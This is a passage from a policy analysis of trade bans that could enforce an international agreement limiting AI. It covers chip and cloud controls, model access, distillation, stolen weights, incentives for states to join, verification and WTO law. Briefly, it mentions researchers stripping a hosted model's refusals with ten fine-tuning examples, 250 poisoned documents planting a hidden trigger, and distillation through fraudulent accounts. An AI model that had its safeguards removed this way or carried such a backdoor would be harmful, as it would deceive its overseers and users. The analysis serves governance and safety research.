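That is 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three. An outsider that wants to compete with the members' AI companies would feel the pressure within a year or two.

But an agreement to limit AI might slow this growth. If the members stopped building huge data centres for training, the outsider's share would fall more slowly, and its old chips would stay competitive for longer. The chips could even become more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If that continued for three years and the outsider learned the methods, its chips could do what would have taken about 23 times as many chips at the start. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict chips and also research on training methods.

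Stockpiles lengthen the delay. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign processors and memory in 2024 and 2025, and was still building chips from them in 2026. The Montreal Protocol gave non-parties at least a year's notice of its trade bans. A similar grace period for AI chips would give governments time to join, but those that didn't intend to join could use it to stockpile.

Waiting also has disadvantages for the members. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip manufacturing may not stay this concentrated for long. Chips that measure their own use would make a ban easier to enforce, but the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough are in use. The millions of chips already sold would not have this ability.

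### Retaliation

China is the only likely outsider that could do serious damage in return, and it has already done so in another trade dispute. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers ran out of magnets and had to halt production.

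In October 2025 China announced much broader export rules, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chipmaking. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year. Within weeks, Trump offered to allow H200 sales. Huang's lobbying could explain the offer just as well as China's pressure, but other governments may reasonably conclude that threatening to restrict rare earth supplies helps a country get chips.

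In Hagen and Schneider's model, a coalition needs just over half the world's countries as members to withstand retaliation. This threshold assumes that every country can retaliate in proportion to its trade, which isn't true of chips and rare earths. Kenya or Peru could do members no noticeable harm in response to a chip ban, while China could disrupt car factories in several countries at once by withholding rare earths. China would also suffer from a long dispute. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

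The members could stockpile rare earths and build refineries elsewhere, but new refineries take years. Until they were running, enforcing the ban might cost a coalition without China far more than the lost chip sales. If China were a founding member, the other members would no longer face that threat, and any country still outside would depend on the coalition for both chips and most rare earths.

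## Can cloud services, model access and AI products be withheld?

Members of an AI agreement could probably stop outsiders from renting large numbers of AI chips. Keeping outsiders from using the members' models would be harder, and refusing every product that outsiders made with AI would be close to impossible. A ban on shipping chips does none of these things, so each would need its own rule.

### Renting chips abroad

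A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a Malaysian data centre. It sends its programs and data over the internet and gets back the results, which may include the weights of a newly trained model. The chips never enter China, so the company does not break a ban on shipping them there.

For years, American law allowed customers abroad to use restricted chips remotely. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded that its rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As a result, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), operators put chips in countries with looser restrictions, including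 some in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and rented them to customers who could not import them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips to China, also supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia.

Congress has been trying to change the law since 2024. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled item as well as its export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote in July, and Tang's mid-November report doesn't mention one. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an American think tank, argues that the Senate version defines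 cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the act passes, BIS will still have to decide which countries, chips and uses to restrict.

Without waiting for Congress, BIS used its existing power over chip shipments to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies.

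A data centre that rents to the wrong customer therefore risks its supply of new chips. A treaty could use the same method to reach countries that have not joined. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 39 countries that host public cloud data centres, 30 of them with chips used for AI. Getting 30 governments to ban rentals to outsiders would be much harder than getting the few that control the chip supply to require buyers to refuse such rentals. But the threat of losing supply would have little effect on a data centre that already has all the chips it wants.

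The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but only 38 days for one of 10^24, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow anyone. The same number of H200s, which are equally fast but have more memory, could run 95 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The American threshold may be low enough to hinder the largest training runs, but an agreement meant to limit the use of stolen models would need a far lower one.

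### Checking who the customer is

The American rule makes chip exporters and data centres find out who owns each customer, directly or indirectly. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. A treaty would also have to choose between location and ownership. If it went by location, a company from a non-party could open an office in a member country and rent whatever it liked. Going by ownership would cover that office, but it would also affect foreign-owned companies that serve the members' own citizens. BIS reduced this effect by exempting the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Enforcing that exemption requires knowing what the chips are used for as well as who rents them.

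*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* outlines an identity check in which the provider records who the customer is, who really owns it, who runs it and what it wants the computing power for. The provider can then add up the customer's chip-hours from its own billing records and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. The paper describes billing records as usable today and identity checks as feasible in the near term. Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. It was right 95% of the time in tests on ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

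A customer can get around these checks by using several providers. A training run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time. If every provider raised a warning at 100,000 hours, a customer who split the work evenly among eight would trigger no warnings. Splitting a training run slows it down, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Inference is easier to split, since each copy of a model can run independently. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work and data as a single system. The rule should catch a training run spread over several sites, but perhaps not a series of unconnected small rentals.

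Chinese developers may already be adjusting. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of the chip research firm's work, reports that they may move training to China and run their models abroad. Members could make this harder by pooling their cloud companies' customer records. The companies would not want competitors to see these, so a neutral body would probably have to hold them.

Shell companies are another way to split an order. Under an earlier American rule, companies in many countries could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year each without a licence. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) pointed out that a buyer could have collected far more by setting up several organisations. Ownership checks are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the provider is able and willing to find out who really owns the customer.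 IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that under the Cloud Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in June, cloud providers could choose whether to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A provider that earns a lot from a suspicious customer would have little reason to report it.

Breaking American export rules can bring fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, prison terms of up to 20 years and the loss of all American exports, according to Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the new rule's effects in South-East Asia. But the data centres are in other countries, and investigators can enter only if those countries' governments let them. Singapore did so in 2025, when its police joined American officials in checking Megaspeed's premises. According to the article,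 Indonesia has promised to enforce the new rule, and Malaysia is considering a law to make data centres disclose their operators and the chips they import. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

It is less certain whether the United States would carry out such threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Enforcement also costs the enforcing side money. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, though some of it may return once data centres get their licences.

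The legal basis for withholding cloud services may also need strengthening. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority in the United States, and a treaty would need similar laws in every member state that hosts large data centres.

An outsider that lost access to rented chips could still buy smuggled or Chinese chips, or look for a data centre whose owner did not need the members' goodwill. China can rely partly on its own chip industry. A country with no chip industry and few data centres would have trouble replacing thousands of rented chips, because a supplier of that many would be hard to find and hard to hide.

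### Blocking access to models

A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests from particular countries. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve. A provider can check a user's internet address, phone number and payment card against such a list. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing service to companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate.

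These blocks are largely the companies' own policy. BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models and to whom they could export them. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed model weights from the export control list, according to Morrison Foerster.

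A treaty could oblige providers to block non-parties. The ban would take effect at once, because a country cut off from a hosted model has no copy to keep using, whereas one that can no longer buy chips can use its old ones for years. But the ban would have to stop much smaller purchases than a ban on chip sales would. A customer needs only hundreds of rented chips for a serious training run, and one working account to use a model. Users can disguise their location or buy access from a reseller, such as the Chinese "transfer stations" that American agencies have described. Even employers struggle to keep staff off prohibited AI services. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned.

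If a block works, the outsider's loss is

value of the blocked model − value of the best substitute

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains $10 billion a year from using the members' best models and could gain $8 billion from the best model it can download free. Blocking its access to the members' models would then cost it only $2 billion a year. The loss might be close to nothing for a company that translates documents, but it could be large for a laboratory working on problems that only the best model can solve.

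The best free models are Chinese, and many American companies use them despite having access to American ones. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and attribute the trend to the models' low price, good performance and ease of customising. This is good evidence that free models are enough for a lot of commercial work, but it does not show that they match the best American models, because a company may reasonably choose a weaker model that costs less.

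Chinese developers released these models despite the American chip controls. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that rivalled leading American systems on reasoning, as a sign that restrictions on chips and access do not by themselves stop developers from building capable models. An outsider still needs hardware to run such a model. The largest need several AI chips, while smaller versions run on ordinary servers but are less capable.

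An agreement could change the gap between blocked and free models. If members limited training but could still publish weights, free models would catch up to the limit, and blocking access would soon do outsiders very little harm. If members also stopped publishing weights, outsiders would keep the last generation of free models, since nobody can recall a downloaded file, and would fall behind only as far as members improved their own models. A ban on publishing weights would achieve little unless China took part.

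Gomes argues that withholding access can also make AI more dangerous by moving users from monitored services to unmonitored models. The owner of a hosted model can watch for requests about weapons and close the account. A user who downloads a model can train away its refusals. But in 2024 researchers also did this to a hosted model that customers were allowed to adjust, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents, so hosting alone does not prevent it. Gomes's argument is strongest where a free substitute is nearly as capable as the blocked model. If no substitute comes close, a dangerous user who loses access also loses an ability they can't get elsewhere.

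### Copying a model through its answers

A few months of illicit access to a model can do lasting damage to a ban, because a developer outside the agreement could use that time for distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. The developer chooses questions that test the skills it wants to copy, and it can start from an open-weight model instead of from scratch. The resulting model is usually worse than the original, particularly on tasks the questions didn't cover, but the developer can keep using it after losing access to the original.

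The leading American developers have all complained of this. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek using its models in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, and Google reported attempts to copy abilities of its Gemini models. American security agencies made similar allegations in September. The developers can see the accounts and the questions, but they can only infer what a competitor did with the answers. They also compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from tighter restrictions on China.

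A provider can limit how much one customer asks, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and hide the detailed reasoning behind an answer. Gomes also lists watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, and "fingerprints" that help identify a model from its behaviour. Neither stops anyone from collecting answers, but they could help prove afterwards that someone did. An honest researcher may send a model thousands of questions, so stricter limits also put off good customers. Distillation also makes a block less valuable over time. Even if members caught nine accounts in ten, the tenth might supply enough answers to improve a model that every outsider could then download.

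### Refusing what an outsider makes with AI

Suppose that a non-party trains a model above the agreement's limit, or steals one, and its companies put the model to work. Members could refuse to buy the results, which would deprive those companies of customers and protect companies in member states from competitors who ignore the limit. The difficulty is telling which goods and services to refuse. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators met the same problem in three degrees, and each has a rough counterpart here:

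| Ozone treaty | AI counterpart | Can a buyer or official recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs themselves | Use of the unlawful model as an online service | Often, if the supplier is known |
| Refrigerators containing CFCs | A robot or program with the model inside | Sometimes, by examining the software |
| Electronics cleaned with CFCs | A drug or machine part that the model helped to design | Hardly ever |

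In 1993, the Montreal Protocol's parties gave up on banning electronics made with ozone-depleting solvents because officials could not reliably detect them. Products designed with AI would be even harder to detect, because a circuit board may carry traces of solvent, but a drug's molecules are the same whether a chemist or an AI model designed it.

Inspectors can get more evidence from an online service. If they suspected that a foreign company was running a stolen model, the model's owner could ask the service and the original the same unusual questions and compare the answers. Further training of the stolen model might make the answers less similar. The test would also not work on a model that the outsider had trained itself, because members would have no original to compare it with.

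Members could check the supplier instead of the product. A company that wanted to sell them AI services would register the models it used and the data centres where it ran them. Inspectors would compare its list of chips and its computing records with what it had declared. Importers would be allowed to buy only from registered companies. If a company or its government refused inspection, members would reject its services without having to prove that any of them came from an unlawful model. The Atlantic tuna commission did something similar when it restricted imports according to the country where a fishing boat was registered, since examining a tuna can't show whether the crew respected the catch limits.

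For ordinary goods, a supplier check would be much more intrusive. A drug company would have to account for every model its chemists had consulted, including one that an employee used at home. Drug regulators already inspect foreign factories, but they check how a company makes the drug, which leaves physical evidence. The company could also buy the finished formula from a separate firm that did the design work. Trager and colleagues would avoid these inquiries by certifying whole countries, but their import rule would still cover goods with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain, so someone would have to trace that chain.

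A supplier check does not catch open-weight models. When an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, it buys nothing from the Chinese developer, and its customers may not know which model they are using. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A government could enforce such a rule on its own contractors by making them declare which models they use and auditing some of them. The chairs also warn that companies would need years to remove the models later, so a ban on their use would be easier for members the earlier they adopted it.

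BIS's threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate chip evasion would avoid the detection problem if they covered goods unrelated to AI, because customs officers can recognise steel or shoes from a given country. But those restrictions would be a general trade sanction, which would cost the members' own consumers much more than refusing to buy AI services and carry a greater risk of retaliation.

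### Which to withhold first

Cloud computing is the best candidate, followed by model access and then AI products:

| | Difficulty of enforcement | Cost to an outsider without its own AI chips | Cost to China as an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Moderate for large rentals, high for small ones | High | Moderate |
| Model access | High | Low to moderate | Low |
| AI services as imports | High | Low | Moderate |
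| Goods designed with AI | Very high | Low | High in theory, low in practice |

Bans are easiest to enforce on things that outsiders need in large quantities and can't easily hide. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which are kept in buildings that use a lot of electricity and can be replaced by only a few manufacturers. Access to a model is harder to block because a single account can be enough. An illicit service usually has to advertise to find customers, but its owner can operate through a company in a member state to avoid being identified. An illicit design is the hardest to detect because nothing in it shows that it is illicit.

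The estimates of how much each measure would hurt a non-member are rougher. A country without its own AI chips would lose its main way to train models or serve many users if it could no longer rent them. If a provider blocked its access to models, free ones could replace much of what it lost. Most such countries export few AI services, so an import ban would hardly affect them. China has its own chips and free models and sells far more abroad, so the import bans rank higher for China than the model ban does. But refusing China's goods would hurt members more than any other measure would, so that threat would be the least credible.

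Bans on cloud services and model access also reinforce each other. A country that lost only model access could rent chips and run a free model on them, and one that lost only cloud services could still pay for a hosted model. A country that lost both would be limited to what it could run on computers it already owned or could smuggle in.

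## Would a state that could use stolen weights still join?

A state with a stolen model would probably still join an AI agreement if it had too few chips to use the model widely, and if joining gave it chips and lawful access to models. A state might stay out if it had plenty of chips or wanted the model only for a few military purposes. Such a state might also join and secretly keep the weights. Most states have few chips, so most of the world could join an agreement while the governments most able to do harm stayed out.

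### The example with a stolen model

In the invented example of 100 identical states, staying out saves 4 and costs 10 × m/100 in lost trade when m states are members, so the tipping point is 40 members. Now suppose an outsider can steal a model from the members, and that the model would be worth 6 to a state with all the chips it wanted. An outsider that is short of chips gets only a share q of that value. Its gain from staying out is

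4 + 6q

and it does better to join only when it would lose more than this in trade.

| Share of the model's value it can use (q) | Gain from staying out | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 members |
| 1/3 | 6 | 60 members |
| 2/3 | 8 | 80 members |
| 1 | 10 | None |

With q = 1, the gain equals the most that an outsider could lose, so joining never becomes strictly better, however many others have joined. With q = 1/3, the tipping point is 60, and paying each joiner 2 brings it back to 40. The same payment with q = 1 would only bring it down to 80. (These figures leave out the trade that a new member gives up with the remaining outsiders, which would raise every tipping point.)

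Withholding chips increases what an outsider loses and lowers q. Suppose chips account for 3 of the 10 that an outsider can lose. If the members kept selling chips, an outsider would gain 10 from staying out and lose at most 7, so it would never join. If withholding chips only raised the maximum loss to 10, the outsider still wouldn't join. If it only lowered q to 1/3, the tipping point would be 86. With both effects, the tipping point is 60.

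The effect on q takes time. MIRI expects outsiders' chips to break down and become obsolete. Breakdowns would reduce q, but obsolescence matters less to a thief than to a developer, because an old chip runs the same stolen model as fast as before. MIRI also argues that outsiders with few chips could not run leading models at a competitive cost. That would discourage a company, but an intelligence agency doesn't have to make a profit.

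The example also assumes that the theft succeeds. If an attempt had a 50% chance of success, a state with ample chips could expect to gain 4 + 3 = 7 by staying out, and there would be a tipping point, at 70, where the original example has none. Guarding the weights better therefore makes joining more attractive without denying anyone anything. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Their defences may stop criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a government.

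Better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, which could slow the development of new models. Companies in a race are reluctant to accept that delay, though it would matter less to them under an agreement that already limited training. But better security can't recover weights that a government stole before the agreement began.

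### Withholding models makes them worth stealing

The value of a stolen model depends on how much better it is than the models the thief could use lawfully. The US Commerce Department used this reasoning to exempt some private models from its 2025 controls on weights. In a passage Gomes quotes, it argued that hostile users would have "no incentive" to divert a private model less powerful than the best open-weight one. By the same logic, refusing a state access to the best models gives it more reason to steal them.

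Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China had limited reason to steal AI until recently (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Lohn said this was changing because the leading models had begun to give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from general release, so if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it".

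In the example, suppose that lawful access to the model through its owner's service is worth 5, slightly less than the 6 that a thief with ample chips would get. A state that has both uses whichever is better. The tipping point then depends on who may buy access:

| Who can buy access | Outsider with ample chips (q = 1) | Outsider short of chips (q = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 members | 40 members |
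| Members only | 50 members | 10 members |
| No other state | None | 60 members |

An outsider with ample chips gains only 1 by stealing the model if everyone can buy access, and 6 if only members can, but the tipping point is 50 either way. Reserving access for members therefore gives this state a much stronger motive to steal without strengthening its motive to join. For the state that is short of chips, the same policy lowers the tipping point from 40 to 10, because lawful access is worth 5 to it and the stolen model only 2. Refusing access to every other state, including members, is the worst option in both columns.

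So the offer of lawful access outweighs the stolen model when access is worth more than 6q. Hosted access helps a country with few chips, because the model runs on the owner's chips. A state that wants a model for military planning or espionage would value hosted access much less, since the owner could read its requests and close its account.

A state might also doubt that its access would last. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government later reversed the order, but Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that other countries had already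 learned from it not to depend on American AI. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as available across borders.

Z.ai must have built that model before the order, so the order can explain only how it was advertised. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Price and quality could account for much of that rise. The episode is better evidence that denying access sends users to free substitutes than that it makes governments steal. States might trust a treaty that guaranteed members' access more than a policy one government can change overnight.

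In Belfield's plan for a joint project among American allies, users in every participating country could reach the project's model through a central service designed to withstand espionage by states. He expects that some members would want the weights themselves, partly because running the model closer to its users is faster, but every additional copy is another that could be stolen. Hosted access can also let others copy the model's abilities through distillation, which NSA, CISA and FBI describe as the core of the accused Chinese companies' development strategy.

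### Three kinds of state

The 100 states in the example are identical, but a ban would affect real states very differently. With other invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Saved by staying out | Gained from a stolen model | Lost if all others join | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer with no chip industry | 1 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 10 | Joins above 30 members |
| Power with its own chips and models | 4 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 5 | Stays out unless paid more than 5 |
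| State that puts security above trade | 4 | 15 × 2/3 = 10 | 10 | Stays out unless paid more than 4 |

**Importers with no chip industry** train no leading models, so they give up little by accepting a limit on training. They resemble the small countries that imported CFCs and joined the Montreal Protocol soon after India and China, even though most of those countries could expect little money from the Multilateral Fund.

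The comparison fails in three ways. A country that imported CFCs needed new supplies every year, but a single server can run a stolen model for years. A government that stole a model could also give copies to friendly countries that could not have stolen it themselves. And many importers have no large data centres, so they would lose much less than 10. Free models reduce the stakes further. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think open-weight models are helping China close the gap with the United States. As those models improve, an importer gains less from theft but also has less need for the members' models.

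China is the only state outside the American alliance system that clearly has its own chips and models. Its position most resembles that of India and China itself around 1990, which joined the Montreal Protocol only after the parties offered money.

But the Montreal Protocol's parties could work out what it cost to convert a refrigerator factory, and nobody has a comparable figure for giving up the chance to lead in AI. China also had eight years before it had to freeze its use of CFCs, and an AI agreement could hardly let the world's second AI power keep training for that long.

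Stolen weights may matter less to China than the freedom to keep training. Its models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. If the members stopped and China continued at its previous pace, it would catch up in about that time, so a stolen model would save it seven months at most. Catching up might take longer, because part of China's progress has come from copying American models, which would no longer be improving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states' incentives when they sign may depend sensitively on this gap.

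Withholding chips can make theft more attractive to such a power. CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage and distillation among the ways China has tried to make up for the computing power that export controls deny it. If training its own model becomes more expensive, stealing one saves it more. But Lohn calls China's incentives mixed, because China blocks American AI services and restricts purchases of American chips. China may also distrust a stolen model, since research Lohn cites shows that 250 documents in a model's training data are enough to plant a hidden trigger.

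China might join to obtain American restraint. In the example, a state benefits from the others' restraint whether it joins or not, but the United States would be unlikely to stop training unless China did too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models AI development as a race between two blocs. In its model, an agreement is more stable when breaking it first adds less to a side's chance of winning, and when the agreement does more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If China joined for these reasons, the trade ban would have contributed little to its decision.

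**A state that puts security above trade** values the model at 15 in the table because it wants it for defence. It can get two thirds of that value with few chips, since a military planning staff or a team of hackers doesn't need to serve millions of customers. The natural comparison is with Israel and North Korea, which have stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its trade bans.

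Losing AI chips would hurt a modern economy more than the chemical bans did, since those bans withheld little that these countries needed. But a stolen model would also be harder to give up than chemical weapons, which have no civilian use, because it could serve a country's ministries and companies as well as its army. Payments might also be less effective than the table suggests, because a government that fears a neighbour may refuse any sum. Letting the two rivals join on the same day, with inspections of both, would address that fear more directly.

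### The member that keeps a copy

A state could also join, buy chips lawfully and hide the weights it had stolen. Suppose there are 50 members and the state can get a third of the model's value without attracting attention. Staying out would leave it 6 − 5 = 1 better off than joining honestly, while joining and keeping the model would leave it 2 better off if nobody found out.

A member caught cheating would lose 5 if the other members cut off trade with it. Counting only that loss, a cheat does worse on average than an honest member if the chance of being caught is more than 2/5. If nearly all states were members, a cheat who was caught would lose about 10, so cheating would leave it worse off if that chance were more than 1/5. Wide membership therefore increases the penalty for cheating, but inspectors still have to find the cheat.

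Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but kept part of its arsenal. Stolen weights are much easier to hide. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on an ordinary hard drive, and destroying one copy in front of inspectors doesn't show that no others exist. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OPCW can send inspectors to a member suspected of cheating on 12 hours' notice, and that the member may not refuse them. A member would have little time to move tonnes of nerve agent, but it could easily wipe a server before the inspectors arrived.

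Inspectors would be more likely to notice that a state was using a model than that it possessed one. They can already visit data centres, count chips and read electricity meters. A large training run, or secretly running a model for millions of people, would take too many chips to hide easily. If a member declared which models it ran, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the member had secretly used a stolen model for that work, the results should not match.

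*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These checks are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a serious hacking operation, which might need only hundreds, could be too small for them. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

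Some checks designed to catch training would not stop a member from running a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Chips in different groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together, but each group could still answer users' questions efficiently. This suits an agreement that bans large training runs and allows the use of existing models, but 128 chips are more than enough to run a stolen one.

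Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how models are run. Most already have supporting commercial technology, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the building, the staff and the software, and it can pass off a stolen model as a permitted one.

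Informants may be more likely than instruments to reveal that a state is using stolen weights. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. But those programmes employed many people over many years. A few technicians can run a stolen model on one server, so fewer people might talk. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would work best if the state used the model widely, which is also when it would gain most from it.

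Preventing theft looks more promising than searching for copies afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre with strong security. This would protect future models, but members would have to assume that some copies of already stolen models were still in use.

### The case that most states would join

Most governments would give up very little by joining, because they have no company that trains leading models, just as most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had no chemical weapons. If they stayed out, they would lose new chips, rented computing and lawful access to the best models. Few of them could steal a leading model, and those that received a copy could not offer it to their whole population. Even a modest trade loss could therefore outweigh what they gained by not joining.

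A coalition led by the United States and China would leave non-members with almost nowhere else to buy chips. Scher and colleagues expect that such a coalition could attract nearly all other states, given the two countries' influence and their lead in AI. MIRI adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) concludes that if both powers restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries, others would have a strong incentive to sign.

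Each new member would also strengthen the ban by leaving outsiders with fewer places to buy chips and smugglers with fewer routes. MIRI proposes that the founders pay for most of the monitoring at first, when it costs most, to make joining cheaper for small countries.

### The case that the important ones would not

The number of members is a poor measure of safety if the danger comes from a few states. The governments most likely to misuse a powerful model have the strongest reasons to resist a trade ban. They may make their own chips, have a stockpile, or need so few chips that smugglers can supply enough. They may also be under sanctions already, so a further ban would do them little extra harm. North Korea has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though nearly every other state has.

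The coalition needed for a strong ban may also never form. President Trump refused in October to work with China on AI safety. If China stayed out, it could sell chips to other outsiders and give away models, so small countries would have less to fear from exclusion. A ban by the United States and its allies would then hurt countries that posed little danger the most, and give China more reason to steal models and build up its chip industry.

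States that joined might not comply. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects inside the agreement, as well as countries outside it, as threats to their plan. A government that expects inspectors to miss a stolen model can join to get chips and still use the weights. The ban might therefore lead a state that would have openly stayed out to join and cheat in secret, and other members might then watch it less closely.

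### Where the two cases part

Both cases could be right about membership. The optimistic one is persuasive about the large number of states without a chip industry, and the pessimistic one about a few others. How much those few matter depends on five facts:

- **Whether China joins at the start.** Without China, the largest alternative chip supplier is outside, along with the outsider most able to run a stolen model.
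- **How many chips a dangerous use needs.** A chip ban can prevent uses that take tens of thousands, but probably not those that take a few hundred, as hacking may.
- **Whether dangerous models exist before the agreement does.** Scher and colleagues designed their plan to stop such models from being trained. They acknowledge that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, the members would need more invasive controls on its use. Lohn's testimony suggests that for hacking, the leading models were already becoming dangerous in early 2026.
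- **How well companies can guard weights.** If theft by a capable government usually fails, the example returns to its original tipping point of 40. The assessments that Mehta reports suggest that companies can't yet count on this.
- **How much harm one state can do.** An agreement can tolerate a few holdouts or cheats if the risks grow with the total use of AI, but not if a single system could cause a catastrophe.

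## Would such bans be lawful under world trade rules?

A ban on selling AI chips to non-parties would break the basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) unless an exception applied. The national security exception is the most promising. It would probably cover a ban aimed at a military rival, but it is less likely to cover a ban on a peaceful country that simply hadn't joined. Because the WTO's appeals court has no judges, the United States could lose such a case without facing a binding ruling, but some of its likely partners would face one if they lost.

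### What the rules require

The parties to a new treaty can't cancel promises they have already made to a country outside it. A non-party that belongs to the WTO could therefore challenge the ban there, but a non-member such as North Korea could not.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, including chips. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods going to or coming from one country must give the same advantage to like goods going to or coming from every WTO member. Article XI prohibits bans and quotas on imports and exports, though it permits duties and taxes. Article XIII requires members to apply any quotas or licences to all countries alike.

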